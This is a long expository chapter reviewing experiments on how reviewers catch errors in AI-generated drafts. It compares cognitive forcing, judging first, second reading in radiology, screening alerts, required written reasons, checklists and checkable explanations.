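Only the full first judgment and the alert produce a record of the reviewer's view. During a delay, the reviewer can think about something else. When help is given on request, a reviewer who always asks immediately might as well have seen the AI's answer from the start.

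### An experiment with meals

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the first three designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten options.

A simulated AI named the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the next highest, which contained little carbohydrate. Its mistakes therefore began with an omission, as when a radiology draft leaves out a nodule.

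Some people worked without AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and some of them also saw a percentage when the AI was unsure. In the three cognitive forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
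|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but people without AI did much better on the same meals. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs. People who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion presumably started about as accurate as those without AI, so if they ended up near the forcing average of 27%, many of them must have chosen the right ingredient and then changed their answer.

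Accuracy over all the meals barely changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages in the table imply that people found the right ingredient in about 72% of those meals when they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 on the rest. If those differences stayed the same at other error rates, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. It could be worthwhile at a lower error rate if following a wrong suggestion did more harm than rejecting a right one.

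#### Who benefited, and who disliked it

The evidence is mixed for the paper's often-cited finding that people disliked the designs that worked. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the simpler ones, but the differences in average trust (3.72 and 3.91) and in wanting to use the system (3.62 and 3.78) could be due to chance. The clearer evidence is that people tended to do better on the meals the AI got wrong when they trusted and liked the system less. This correlation may arise partly because some people noticed the AI's mistakes and lowered their ratings.

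Buçinca and colleagues also gave participants a short questionnaire on "need for cognition" (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and split them into two halves by score.

| When the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, enjoy effortful thinking more | 8% | 29% |
| Right ingredient, enjoy it less | 9% | 26% |
| Right ingredient and best substitute, enjoy it more | 2% | 11% |
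| Right ingredient and best substitute, enjoy it less | 3% | 6% |

The people who enjoy effortful thinking and those who enjoy it less both became much better at finding the ingredient, but only the first group improved significantly at giving the complete answer. That group was already better at the task, so Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap.

This half also liked forcing less. Their average rating for wanting to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44, while the other half's ratings didn't change significantly. If a company introduced such a design and then surveyed its staff, most of the complaints might come from the people the design had helped most.

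The participants were laypeople doing a 15-minute task with nothing serious at stake. Buçinca and colleagues expect the result to generalise because experts also take mental shortcuts, but an expert has a stronger first view to defend.

### Is it enough to make people stop and think?

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman writes on a statistics blog that she is disappointed by research of this kind. If an interruption is enough to improve people's decisions, the study may show little more than that they weren't paying attention. She thinks the harder cases are those where people reason carefully from mistaken beliefs. A radiologist who wrongly thinks that a shadow is harmless will record that view just as confidently before seeing the draft as after.

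Hullman still sees a use for such experiments because the effect of an interruption shows how much attention alone can achieve, which gives researchers a baseline for more elaborate designs. By that standard, a new kind of explanation or mark should work better than a 30-second wait.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying up council minutes. For each task, the AI produced a plan and a draft that followed it. In three of the five tasks, the researchers had put an error in the plan that carried over into the draft. After reading both, people rated how ready the output was, answered a forcing question about the plan, and rated the output again.

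One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed. A second had to identify the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort, and asking both questions seemed not to help further. The difference between the two questions suggests that the effect didn't come from the interruption alone. But participants thought the question about the most important step was more helpful, so designers can't rely on users to tell them which question works.

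This experiment used realistic drafts of up to 650 words, which is rare. However, people saw the draft before they answered any questions, and they judged whether it was ready instead of repairing it. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of question matters, but not whether recording a judgment before seeing the draft would have worked better.

### Concurrent readers and second readers

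Radiologists have faced this choice since they began using computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, distinguishes three arrangements. When the AI is a concurrent reader, the radiologist sees its marks while interpreting the scan. When it is a second reader, the radiologist sees them only after finishing. When it is a first reader, the radiologist checks only what the AI has found, and no AI was licensed for clinical use in that way when the guide was written.

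A radiologist who opens an AI draft and reads through it is close to that third arrangement. In theory they still interpret the whole image, but the software doesn't require it. In second reading, the radiologist judges the image before seeing the AI's output, and most of the evidence on this approach comes from searches for a single kind of finding, such as lung nodules.

According to the guide, several studies found that concurrent reading was faster than second reading and only slightly less accurate. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of CT studies on lung nodules, found that adding CAD as a second reader lengthened reading by a pooled average of 78 seconds per scan, while adding it as a concurrent reader shortened reading by 11 seconds. Neither change was statistically significant, so the true effects could be quite different. According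 to the review, second reading also lets radiologists keep practising interpretation without help, since they can't "unsee" marks that were there from the start.

Seeing someone else's findings first can also help a lot. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists read 369 chest scans from a British lung-cancer trial, either on their own or starting from nodules that a radiographer had marked. They found 77.5% of the nodules on their own and 90.8% with the marks, and average reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes. But with the marks, they also marked more spots that weren't nodules, up from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan.

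The radiologists first reviewed the radiographer's nodules and then searched for others. A reviewer who reads the draft, glances at the image and signs skips that second search. The study didn't test showing the marks after an independent reading, which might have raised detection just as much.

### Do people change their minds after a first judgment?

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's answers and could revise their own.

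The eight radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 decisions after seeing the AI's answer. Even where the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer just 5% of the time. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its answer from the start recorded the finding in 71% of cases, while those who judged first recorded it in 65%. For findings that needed immediate care, the gap was only two percentage points, perhaps because radiologists looked carefully for these anyway.

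Radiologists were 91% accurate overall when they saw the AI's answers from the start and 90% accurate when they formed their own judgment first. The AI alone scored 94%, so most of the radiologists' disagreements with it made their results worse. The researchers looked separately at findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, to see how the effect depended on the quality of the advice.

| Accuracy on these findings | AI visible from the start | Judgment first |
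|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small for a study with 19 people, and chance could account for them. If they are real, judging first gains four points when the AI is wrong and loses two when it is right, so it helps overall only if the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings. The meal experiment gave a threshold of about one in five. An AI draft with one wrong statement among many correct ones is well below both thresholds. For such drafts, judging first is justified only if missing an error does more harm than rejecting good advice, as it may when the draft names the wrong lung.

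The radiologists also called the AI's advice useful for only 17% of images when they saw it after making their own judgment, compared with 36% when it was visible from the start, though this difference could be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a decision they have just made.

Physicians revised their answers much more readily in a trial of diagnostic reasoning. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 physicians written patient cases and a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85% on average. Those who had to answer first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but physicians who used the AI from the start scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by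 8.9 points.

After seeing the AI's analysis, the physicians who had answered first improved their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. They may have changed more than the veterinary radiologists partly because they saw a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of both, while the veterinary radiologists only saw new labels next to 33 answers they had already given. But the researchers planted no errors and the AI did very well on its own, so the trial mainly shows whether physicians accept good advice.

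### Giving up a correct first view

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues (2026) in Milan tested how bad AI advice affects radiologists. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI ratings, and with AI ratings plus heatmaps of the image areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on the BI-RADS scale.

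For some of these altered cases, the AI's rating appeared before the radiologist had decided. For others, it appeared after a first reading.

| | AI rating only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI first: followed the wrong rating | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI second: gave up a correct first view | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two rates in the first column measure different things, so they don't show that the order makes no difference. The AI-first rate can include cases in which the radiologist would have chosen the same wrong rating without any AI. The AI-second rate excludes those cases because it counts only correct first views that the radiologist gave up. If radiologists misjudged some of the 180 AI-second cases at first, the risk of giving up a correct first view was higher than 33.9%. For example, if their first view was correct in 86% of the cases,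 which was their unaided accuracy on the mammograms with unaltered ratings, they gave up 61 of about 155 correct views, or 39%.

The study doesn't compare the share of final ratings that were wrong under each order, so it can't show that judging first failed. It does show that even specialists sometimes abandoned correct answers they had written down. The researchers still recommend a documented first reading as part of a safer workflow. If a radiologist later changes their mind, the hospital can use the record to check whether the change was a mistake.

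The fall in the second column may overstate the effect of the heatmaps. Radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the third and final round, after reading the same mammograms twice. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following a wrong rating were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps, which would reduce 36% to about 24%, not 18%. The researchers had also altered the AI's ratings, while its heatmaps may still have highlighted the right areas, so a heatmap could have contradicted the rating beside it. A real AI error is more likely to affect both the heatmap and the rating.

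AuntMinnieEurope notes that half of the mammograms showed cancer and that the AI was wrong far more often than a tool in daily use would be. It can also be hard to call a one-category shift an error, because neighbouring ratings sometimes lead to the same treatment.

A change of mind can follow a second look at the image or simple deference, and the final rating doesn't reveal which. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for changing a first rating after they saw the AI's. Some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said that they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, trust in the AI was the main reason. Software could therefore show the disputed part of the image again before it accepts a revision. (Asking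 for a written reason is a separate design.)

### Alerts after the radiologist's own reading

If people revise too rarely in one study and too often in another, designers might do better to interrupt them only when a disagreement matters. The German study PRAIM tested this in routine breast screening. Its report, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025), covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists between 2021 and 2023. The radiologists used the AI software for 260,739 of the women.

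The software had a "safety net". The radiologist read the mammogram first. If they judged it normal but the AI found it highly suspicious, an alert showed them the suspicious area, and they could accept or reject the suggestion.

- The AI found 3,959 mammograms suspicious enough for an alert.
- Radiologists had judged 2,233 of these normal, and so saw the alert.
- They accepted 1,077 alerts, a little under half.
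- These led to 541 further examinations and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Each radiologist saw an alert on fewer than one in a hundred mammograms. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, while about six in every thousand women screened were diagnosed with cancer. An alert was therefore a much better reason to look again than most of the marks the professional translators saw.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, and they called back slightly fewer women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that the radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the alerts. That may overstate it, because a second radiologist read each mammogram independently and might have flagged some of them. Some of the alerts that radiologists rejected may also have been correct, but those cancers would only come to light in later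 years.

PRAIM wasn't a randomised trial. Radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some used it mainly for mammograms that the AI had already tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this statistically. Several authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

PRAIM wasn't entirely a judgment-first design, because radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tags before they opened the images. The AI tagged 59% of the mammograms in its group as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on one without a tag or an alert. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tags may exploit automation bias, which would help reduce unnecessary callbacks. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the tagged mammograms, but the study couldn't count any that both they and the AI missed.

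In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) used AI even later, after two radiologists had read each mammogram, to pick out cases for further review. They estimate that this could find 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. Several of the researchers worked for the company that developed the AI.

In both designs, the person does the work and the AI checks it. In radiology, the radiologist would dictate the report as usual, and the AI would compare it with its own reading and raise an alert if, for instance, the two placed a finding in different lungs. The AI's errors could then reach the patient only if the radiologist accepted a wrong alert. But the radiologist would have to dictate the whole report, so the hospital would lose the time it bought the drafting software to save.

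### First judgments for long drafts

A mammogram rating is a single choice, but a draft may contain dozens of statements. A reviewer who recorded a view on each one beforehand would be writing the text a second time. The first judgment needs to be much shorter than the draft but still cover the errors that would do the most harm.

For a radiology report, this could be a list of findings. One model is the set of 33 questions in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which took radiologists about three minutes per image, including the time spent on the AI's answers. But a list with default answers is already a kind of draft, as a report template is. Every question in the experiment started with the answer "no" and a likelihood of 0%. About three quarters of the likelihoods stayed at 0%, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the radiologists had judged those findings absent or had left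 the default alone.

A blank list avoids this problem. In that experiment, only 7% of the possible findings were present, or two or three per X-ray, so a list of what the radiologist sees would usually be short. It should include the side and approximate size of each finding, since the word "effusion" alone wouldn't show that the draft names the wrong lung. The form could also include one or two dangerous findings that the radiologist must rule out.

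Before reading a draft letter, the reviewer can write down the points it has to make. For the insurance letter, a clerk might look up the policy and note "60 days to claim, refused because late, how to appeal". The false deadline of 30 days would then conflict with the note, despite the AI's high confidence in it. Listing the expected points should be especially useful for finding omissions. If the people who edited AI drafts for the cooking video had first watched it and listed the ingredients, most would probably have listed the missing baking powder.

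A programmer can write a test before reading the AI's code. Suppose the program is meant to add up the price of an order. The programmer knows from that purpose alone that an order with no items should cost nothing, and can write a test for this and run it on the code. The computer compares the actual result with the expected one, so how convincing the code looks doesn't affect the outcome. The test is also independent of the AI, unlike one the AI wrote. But the programmer has to know how to call the program, and the test doesn't cover cases they didn't think of.

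These designs follow from the mechanism, but experiments measuring their effect on catch rates seem to be lacking. Reviewers might check the points on their list and skim the rest, much as they might neglect unmarked text. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors without a list. With a list that covers 40% of the errors, suppose they catch 90% of those. If they still catch half of the other errors, their total rises to 66%. If they catch only 20% of the others, it falls to 48%, slightly worse than without a list.

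Someone also has to compare the reviewer's list with the draft. If the AI that wrote the draft does this, the software should finish and store the draft before the AI receives the list, so that the list can't influence the draft. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians entered their own answers together with the case, and the AI was supposed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In 48% of a sample of such cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list, compared with 3% when the AI hadn't seen any answers. The AI had apparently anchored on the physician's answers. If a radiologist's mistaken note influences the draft in the same way, the two will agree and the mistake will look confirmed.

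#### Why it saves little in translation

A translator has to translate a sentence, at least mentally, to form an independent view of how it should read in Italian. By then most of the work is done, and the machine's version can save little more than typing. But a radiologist already has to interpret the image to review a draft report, and noting down three findings takes far less time than writing the report.

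A difference between two translations is also weak evidence of an error, since most sentences have several good translations. A translator who has just composed their own version may prefer it and change a machine translation that was already good. In full post-editing, these changes would raise the false-alarm rate and slow the work without making the text more accurate.

A partial first judgment may still be worthwhile. Before opening the translation, the translator could underline each number, name and negation in the source. This might have helped translators catch the missing negation that many overlooked in the experiment by Sarti and colleagues. Underlining takes seconds per paragraph and doesn't commit the translator to a wording.

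### What a first judgment costs in time

Estimates of the time added by judging first range from nothing to more than a minute per case. In the veterinary experiment, radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image under both workflows, although those who judged first were more likely to feel that the AI had slowed them down. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took 688 seconds when physicians answered first and 631 when they could use the AI from the start, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to answer first didn't do so in every case. Without those six, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. In a busy clinic, more people might skip the initial judgment.

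In the experiment by Acosta and colleagues, radiologists saved 138 seconds per report. Second reading added 78 seconds for lung nodules, which would take up more than half of that saving, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks. A radiologist who already interprets the image before reading the draft would lose much less time, because the only new work is writing down the findings.

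Whether 78 seconds is too long depends mainly on how often the drafts are wrong. In the earlier example with Lijo's formula, catching an error saved 590 minutes of later work. If 10% of drafts contain an error, a 78-second first judgment saves as much time as it takes when it raises the catch rate by just over 2 percentage points. If only 1% do, it has to raise the catch rate by 22 points. This calculation leaves out rejections of good text, which the experiments suggest would also increase. It also leaves out benefits such as keeping the radiologist in practice and the mock jurors' greater leniency towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice.

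Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A hospital could, for example, ask for a first judgment when the AI's confidence in its draft is low. But radiologists would soon learn to associate the request with low confidence, so it would flag the whole report as uncertain. They might read more carefully when asked for a first judgment and less carefully when not asked, including when a wrong draft had high confidence. Choosing some of the cases at random would make the request less informative, but radiologists would then have to make some first judgments in cases where the draft was probably sound.

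## Does it help to make reviewers justify each decision?

A designer can also show the reviewer the draft straight away and then require more than a signature, such as a separate decision on each item, a written reason for each decision, or a completed checklist.

In the most direct experiment on written reasons, students accepted 65% of flawed AI suggestions when they only had to decide on each one, and 41% when they also had to write a reason. Having to write reasons did not make them less likely to accept sound suggestions. Deciding on each suggestion separately, without giving reasons, seems to have made little difference, and the evidence for checklists is weaker.

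### Why accepting everything is cheaper

AI writing assistants often return a long list of suggested changes and then ask whether to apply them all. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Think Before You Accept* that this makes accepting everything take much less effort than choosing. Accepting the whole list takes one click, while accepting part of it requires evaluating and acting on every item. In a case study they cite, students at a language institute in China described clicking "accept, accept" on whatever ChatGPT proposed. Signing a radiology draft is similar, because one signature accepts every sentence, but correcting a mistaken "left" means going back to the image and editing the text.

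If reviewers have to accept or reject each item separately, both choices take one click. But clicking "accept" eight times is still quicker than working out whether a suggestion is sound. Requiring a written reason makes careless acceptance take more effort, provided that reviewers have to justify acceptances as well as rejections. If they had to give reasons only for rejecting the AI's text, accepting it would be even more attractive.

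### An experiment with students' own proposals

Tao and colleagues ran their experiment in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis that would help settle a debate about teaching methods. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the researchers had instructed the model to put a different kind of flaw in each of the others:

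- Fabrication: an invented or misapplied theory, supported by references that don't exist.
- Decontextualisation: a data source that had nothing to do with the student's question.
- Invalid inference: an illogical interpretation of the results the analysis might produce.
- Genre mismatch: a structure that put the main hypothesis after a long background section, which doesn't suit a proposal.

Of 152 randomly sampled suggestions, 147 were sound or flawed in the way the researchers intended. All students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. The main comparison was between 65 students who only accepted or rejected each suggestion and 64 who also wrote a brief reason each time.

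| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

If we treat each suggestion as a small draft, the catch rate rose from 35% to 59% and the false-alarm rate fell from 19% to 14%. Students accepted significantly fewer suggestions with each of the four kinds of flaw. The drop in false alarms could be due to chance, but there is no sign that students became more suspicious of everything. This result is better than what Buçinca and colleagues got from delays and required first guesses, which reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right.

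A third group of 62 students started with the choice that commercial tools offer: accept all, reject all or accept some. Because of a configuration error, students who chose "some" could then select only one suggestion. Their individual selections can't be used, but the first choice is still valid. In that choice, 32% accepted everything, almost the same as the 31% who accepted all eight suggestions one at a time.

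Tao and colleagues conclude that separate decisions don't by themselves change how people decide, but their data support only a narrower conclusion. With groups of this size, the true difference in wholesale acceptance could be more than ten percentage points in either direction. Without the lost selections, nobody can tell whether students who chose "some" would have accepted more flawed suggestions than students who had to decide on each.

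### What students wrote

Many of the reasons were shallow. The most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Other students applied a general rule without checking whether it fitted their proposal. For example, one accepted the fabricated theory with the comment "extra evidence always nice". Students also repeated the benefits stated by the AI, such as better flow. Some gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for every flawed suggestion they rejected.

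Even when students correctly rejected the fabricated theory, their reasons often had little to do with its flaw. Of the students who rejected it, 24 objected that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of those 24 gave no other reason. Only 14 questioned whether the theory was true. A student who rejects evidence because it contradicts their hypothesis would also reject genuine evidence that does so. Such rejections still count as successes in the experiment, so the catch rate of 59% overstates how well students understood what was wrong.

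The students did better on the invalid inference, where most of those who rejected it identified the faulty logic. That flaw was visible in the suggestion itself, whereas students had to know the subject or look up the reference to expose the fabricated theory. Tao and colleagues therefore worry that requiring reasons may mainly help people who already know enough to use them, and they suggest asking more specific questions about what to check and what evidence to look for. For the X-ray draft, "On which side of the image is the fluid?" would be harder to answer without looking than "Why do you accept this sentence?"

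### Reasons, time and the kind of question

Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was 121 seconds without reasons and 297 seconds with them, or about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. The benefit may have come from the extra time rather than the writing itself. Being asked for a reason may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad, although a general hint should have lowered acceptance of the sound ones too. Tao and colleagues suggest adding a group that writes something equally long but unrelated to the suggestion's quality.

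Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than current models usually produce. At that rate, students spent about three extra minutes on reasons for each flawed suggestion they kept out. If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed and everything else stayed the same, they would spend about half an hour for each one kept out. That would still be worthwhile to prevent an error that causes ten hours of later work, but not to prevent a clumsy phrase. The low-prevalence effect could make the actual time even longer.

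The students were also reviewing suggestions for proposals they had just written, so they knew the material, like the reporters at Bergens Tidende. Someone reviewing a stranger's case might have less to say. Nobody assessed the revised proposals, so the experiment doesn't show that they were better.

The wording of the question may matter, but the evidence is thin. The question about assumptions did best in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, yet people who answered it did not accept significantly fewer faulty outputs than people who answered no question. The paper's adjusted analysis also contradicts its raw figures on whether that question made people more accurate.

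Another way to make people reason is to give them an incomplete explanation and let them fill in the rest. Two experiments from 2025 tested this, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations worked better than none, but full explanations worked better still. Full explanations may have helped because people could check them directly, for example by adding up the distances along a path. When people can't check an explanation, as with the laypeople who received a language model's medical reasoning, it can make a wrong answer more convincing.

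### Explaining code before using it

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the closest test with AI-written code. Seventy-eight novice programmers had 90 minutes to build a web application for course sign-up. One third worked without AI, one third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and one third used it with an "explanation gate". Whenever programmers in this last group tried to insert AI-written code, they had to explain how it worked. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 1 to 5, and the code stayed locked until the score reached 3.

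Sankaranarayanan then removed access to AI and put a bug into everyone's program. A newly added course appeared on the screen but vanished when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

| | No AI | AI without gate | AI with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes to build the program | 88 | 48 | 65 |
| Repaired the bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Novices who had explained the code were much better at repairing it later. But the gate's standard question was "How does it handle state updates?", meaning how the program keeps track of changing information, and the bug was a fault in how it did this. The question had therefore already directed participants to the topic of the test. In ordinary work nobody knows in advance where the error will be, so the benefit would probably be smaller. The experiment also tested whether participants could repair a bug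 they knew existed, not whether they would have caught an error in the AI's code before accepting it.

The gate might remedy empty reasons, since the software would have rejected "worth adding". People needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass, and 62% of the rejected explanations just repeated the request or the names in the code. Most people passed after one round of feedback, though 72% initially called the gate annoying or an obstacle. The remedy depends on the second model recognising a good explanation, and a reviewer in a hurry could ask a chatbot to write one.

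### Checklists and guided reading in code review

Making reviewers justify their decision on each item in a draft doesn't cover omissions, because they don't have to give a reason for a nodule that the draft leaves out. A checklist can include a question about nodules whether or not the draft mentions them.

Software researchers have studied checklists for decades, comparing them with "ad hoc" reading, in which reviewers proceed as they like. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review about 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote users' unencrypted passwords to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break.

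| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security flaws, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security flaws, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Telling people what kind of error to look for helped a great deal. Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even when it contained only items relevant to this code. Many of those who missed the weak algorithm said they lacked the knowledge, and a checklist item may not supply it. The researchers had removed other faults from the code, so the experiment can't show whether people who concentrate on security overlook them. They might, just as reviewers might overlook the unmarked parts of a draft when marks direct their attention to the rest.

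Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, went further and tested a guided checklist. It led reviewers through the code one piece at a time, showed only the questions relevant to that piece, and required them to tick each item before moving on. They analysed results from 67 professional developers, most of whom had little experience of reviewing. Each developer reviewed three code changes containing 22 defects in total.

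| | No aid | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, all changes | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Defects found, smallest change | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Average total minutes | 51 | 52 | 82 |

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues found no strong relationship between guidance and performance. The guided checklist may have helped with the smallest change, but overall, reviewers using it took 31 minutes longer for almost no gain. Everyone found so few defects that a benefit would have been hard to detect, and more than half the developers had already worked over eight hours that day. We can conclude little from this about experienced reviewers who are fresh.

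Older experiments disagree about whether checklists help. In their survey, Braz and colleagues describe one in which students using a checklist found more defects and raised half as many false alarms. They also describe *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), which found no significant difference in efficiency.

Step-by-step guidance may suit debugging better than code review. In *Explicit Programming Strategies* (2019), programmers who followed a step-by-step strategy made significantly more progress in finding a bug than those who chose their own approach, though few people chose such strategies unprompted. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes expert reviewers as reading code opportunistically rather than in a fixed order, so a fixed sequence of questions could get in their way.

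Nobody seems to have repeated these controlled experiments on AI-written code. Programmers are publishing checklists for it anyway, and several appear among the sources of *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). *AIRA* (2026) proposes a more formal checklist, in which the reviewer marks each check as "pass", "fail" or "unknown". Its validation scanned code for the problems on the list but did not test whether people find more errors with it. The form also has the familiar weakness of making "pass" the easier answer, because a "pass" requires only the mark, while a "fail" also requires a file, a line number and a description.

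### Do required reasons become a formality?

The main objection to all these demands is that people learn to satisfy them without thinking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a forcing step can improve average results in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. It also warns against adding such a step while keeping an impossible deadline, because the step then takes time that reviewers need for the most serious cases.

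The students' reasons partly support the objection. Students copied and pasted phrases within a single session, and the ten who accepted everything despite having to give reasons mostly wrote short, superficial ones. Someone who writes reasons all day would have more practice at this and, as with approval fatigue, more cause to stop reading. Still, the requirement improved students' decisions even though many reasons were poor, so a brief reason doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to think, and it can be sufficient, as when a radiologist writes "wrong side".

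The length of the reasons is therefore a poor test of whether the design still works. A better test would follow reviewers for several weeks, require reasons from only some of them, and use drafts whose errors the researchers already know. If writing reasons becomes a formality, the two groups' catch rates should converge, even though reviewers still fill in every box. If it builds a habit of checking, the group required to give reasons should keep catching more errors, and might continue to do so for a while after the requirement ends.

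No study seems to have tested whether making reviewers justify each decision helps. The closest is one by Alshehri and colleagues (2026), which Tao and colleagues describe. Students logged how they used AI in writing and why they accepted or rejected its suggestions. Their fluency improved, as did their own ratings of their critical thinking. But the logs were part of a wider teaching programme, so their separate effect is unknown, and the study didn't measure how students responded to individual suggestions. Some instructors in Australia already require a similar log, with 50 to 75 words of justification for each AI output.

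## Can a draft be made easier to check?

Written reasons and checklists add to the work of reviewing each draft. Designers could instead make errors quicker to find, so that even a reviewer in a hurry has a reason to look. They could link the sentence about the effusion to the area of the image it describes, translate a foreign text back into the reviewer's language, or have a second AI point out likely errors.

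These aids seem to work best when they give the reviewer something to compare with the draft. Physicians who couldn't read Chinese correctly rejected one dangerous translation 94% of the time when they saw it translated back into English, but only 53% of the time when they saw an AI's rating of its quality. Programmers given an AI's review of some code found no more of the faults planted in the code than programmers without one.

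### Checking a route through a maze

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked online workers which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers varied how hard the task was by using mazes 10, 25 or 50 squares wide, and how hard the AI's answer was to check by changing how the AI explained it. Whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the route in the explanation went through a wall.

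On the hardest mazes, workers saw one of five versions.

| What workers saw | How a mistake showed | Wrong exits accepted, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested exit only | It didn't | |
| Written directions ("left, left, up") | One step crossed a wall | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route | The line crossed a wall | Fewer |
| Highlighted route that stopped at the wall | The line ended early | Fewer |
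| Highlighted route that turned blue after the wall | The line changed colour | None accepted |

The last result comes from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions. On the easy and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference. People could solve an easy maze about as quickly as they could check the route.

In another experiment, 114 workers earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes a further test in which workers could give up some of their pay to get the AI's help. They valued the help more when the maze was harder or the explanation simpler. These results fit the assumption behind Lijo's formula that people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake.

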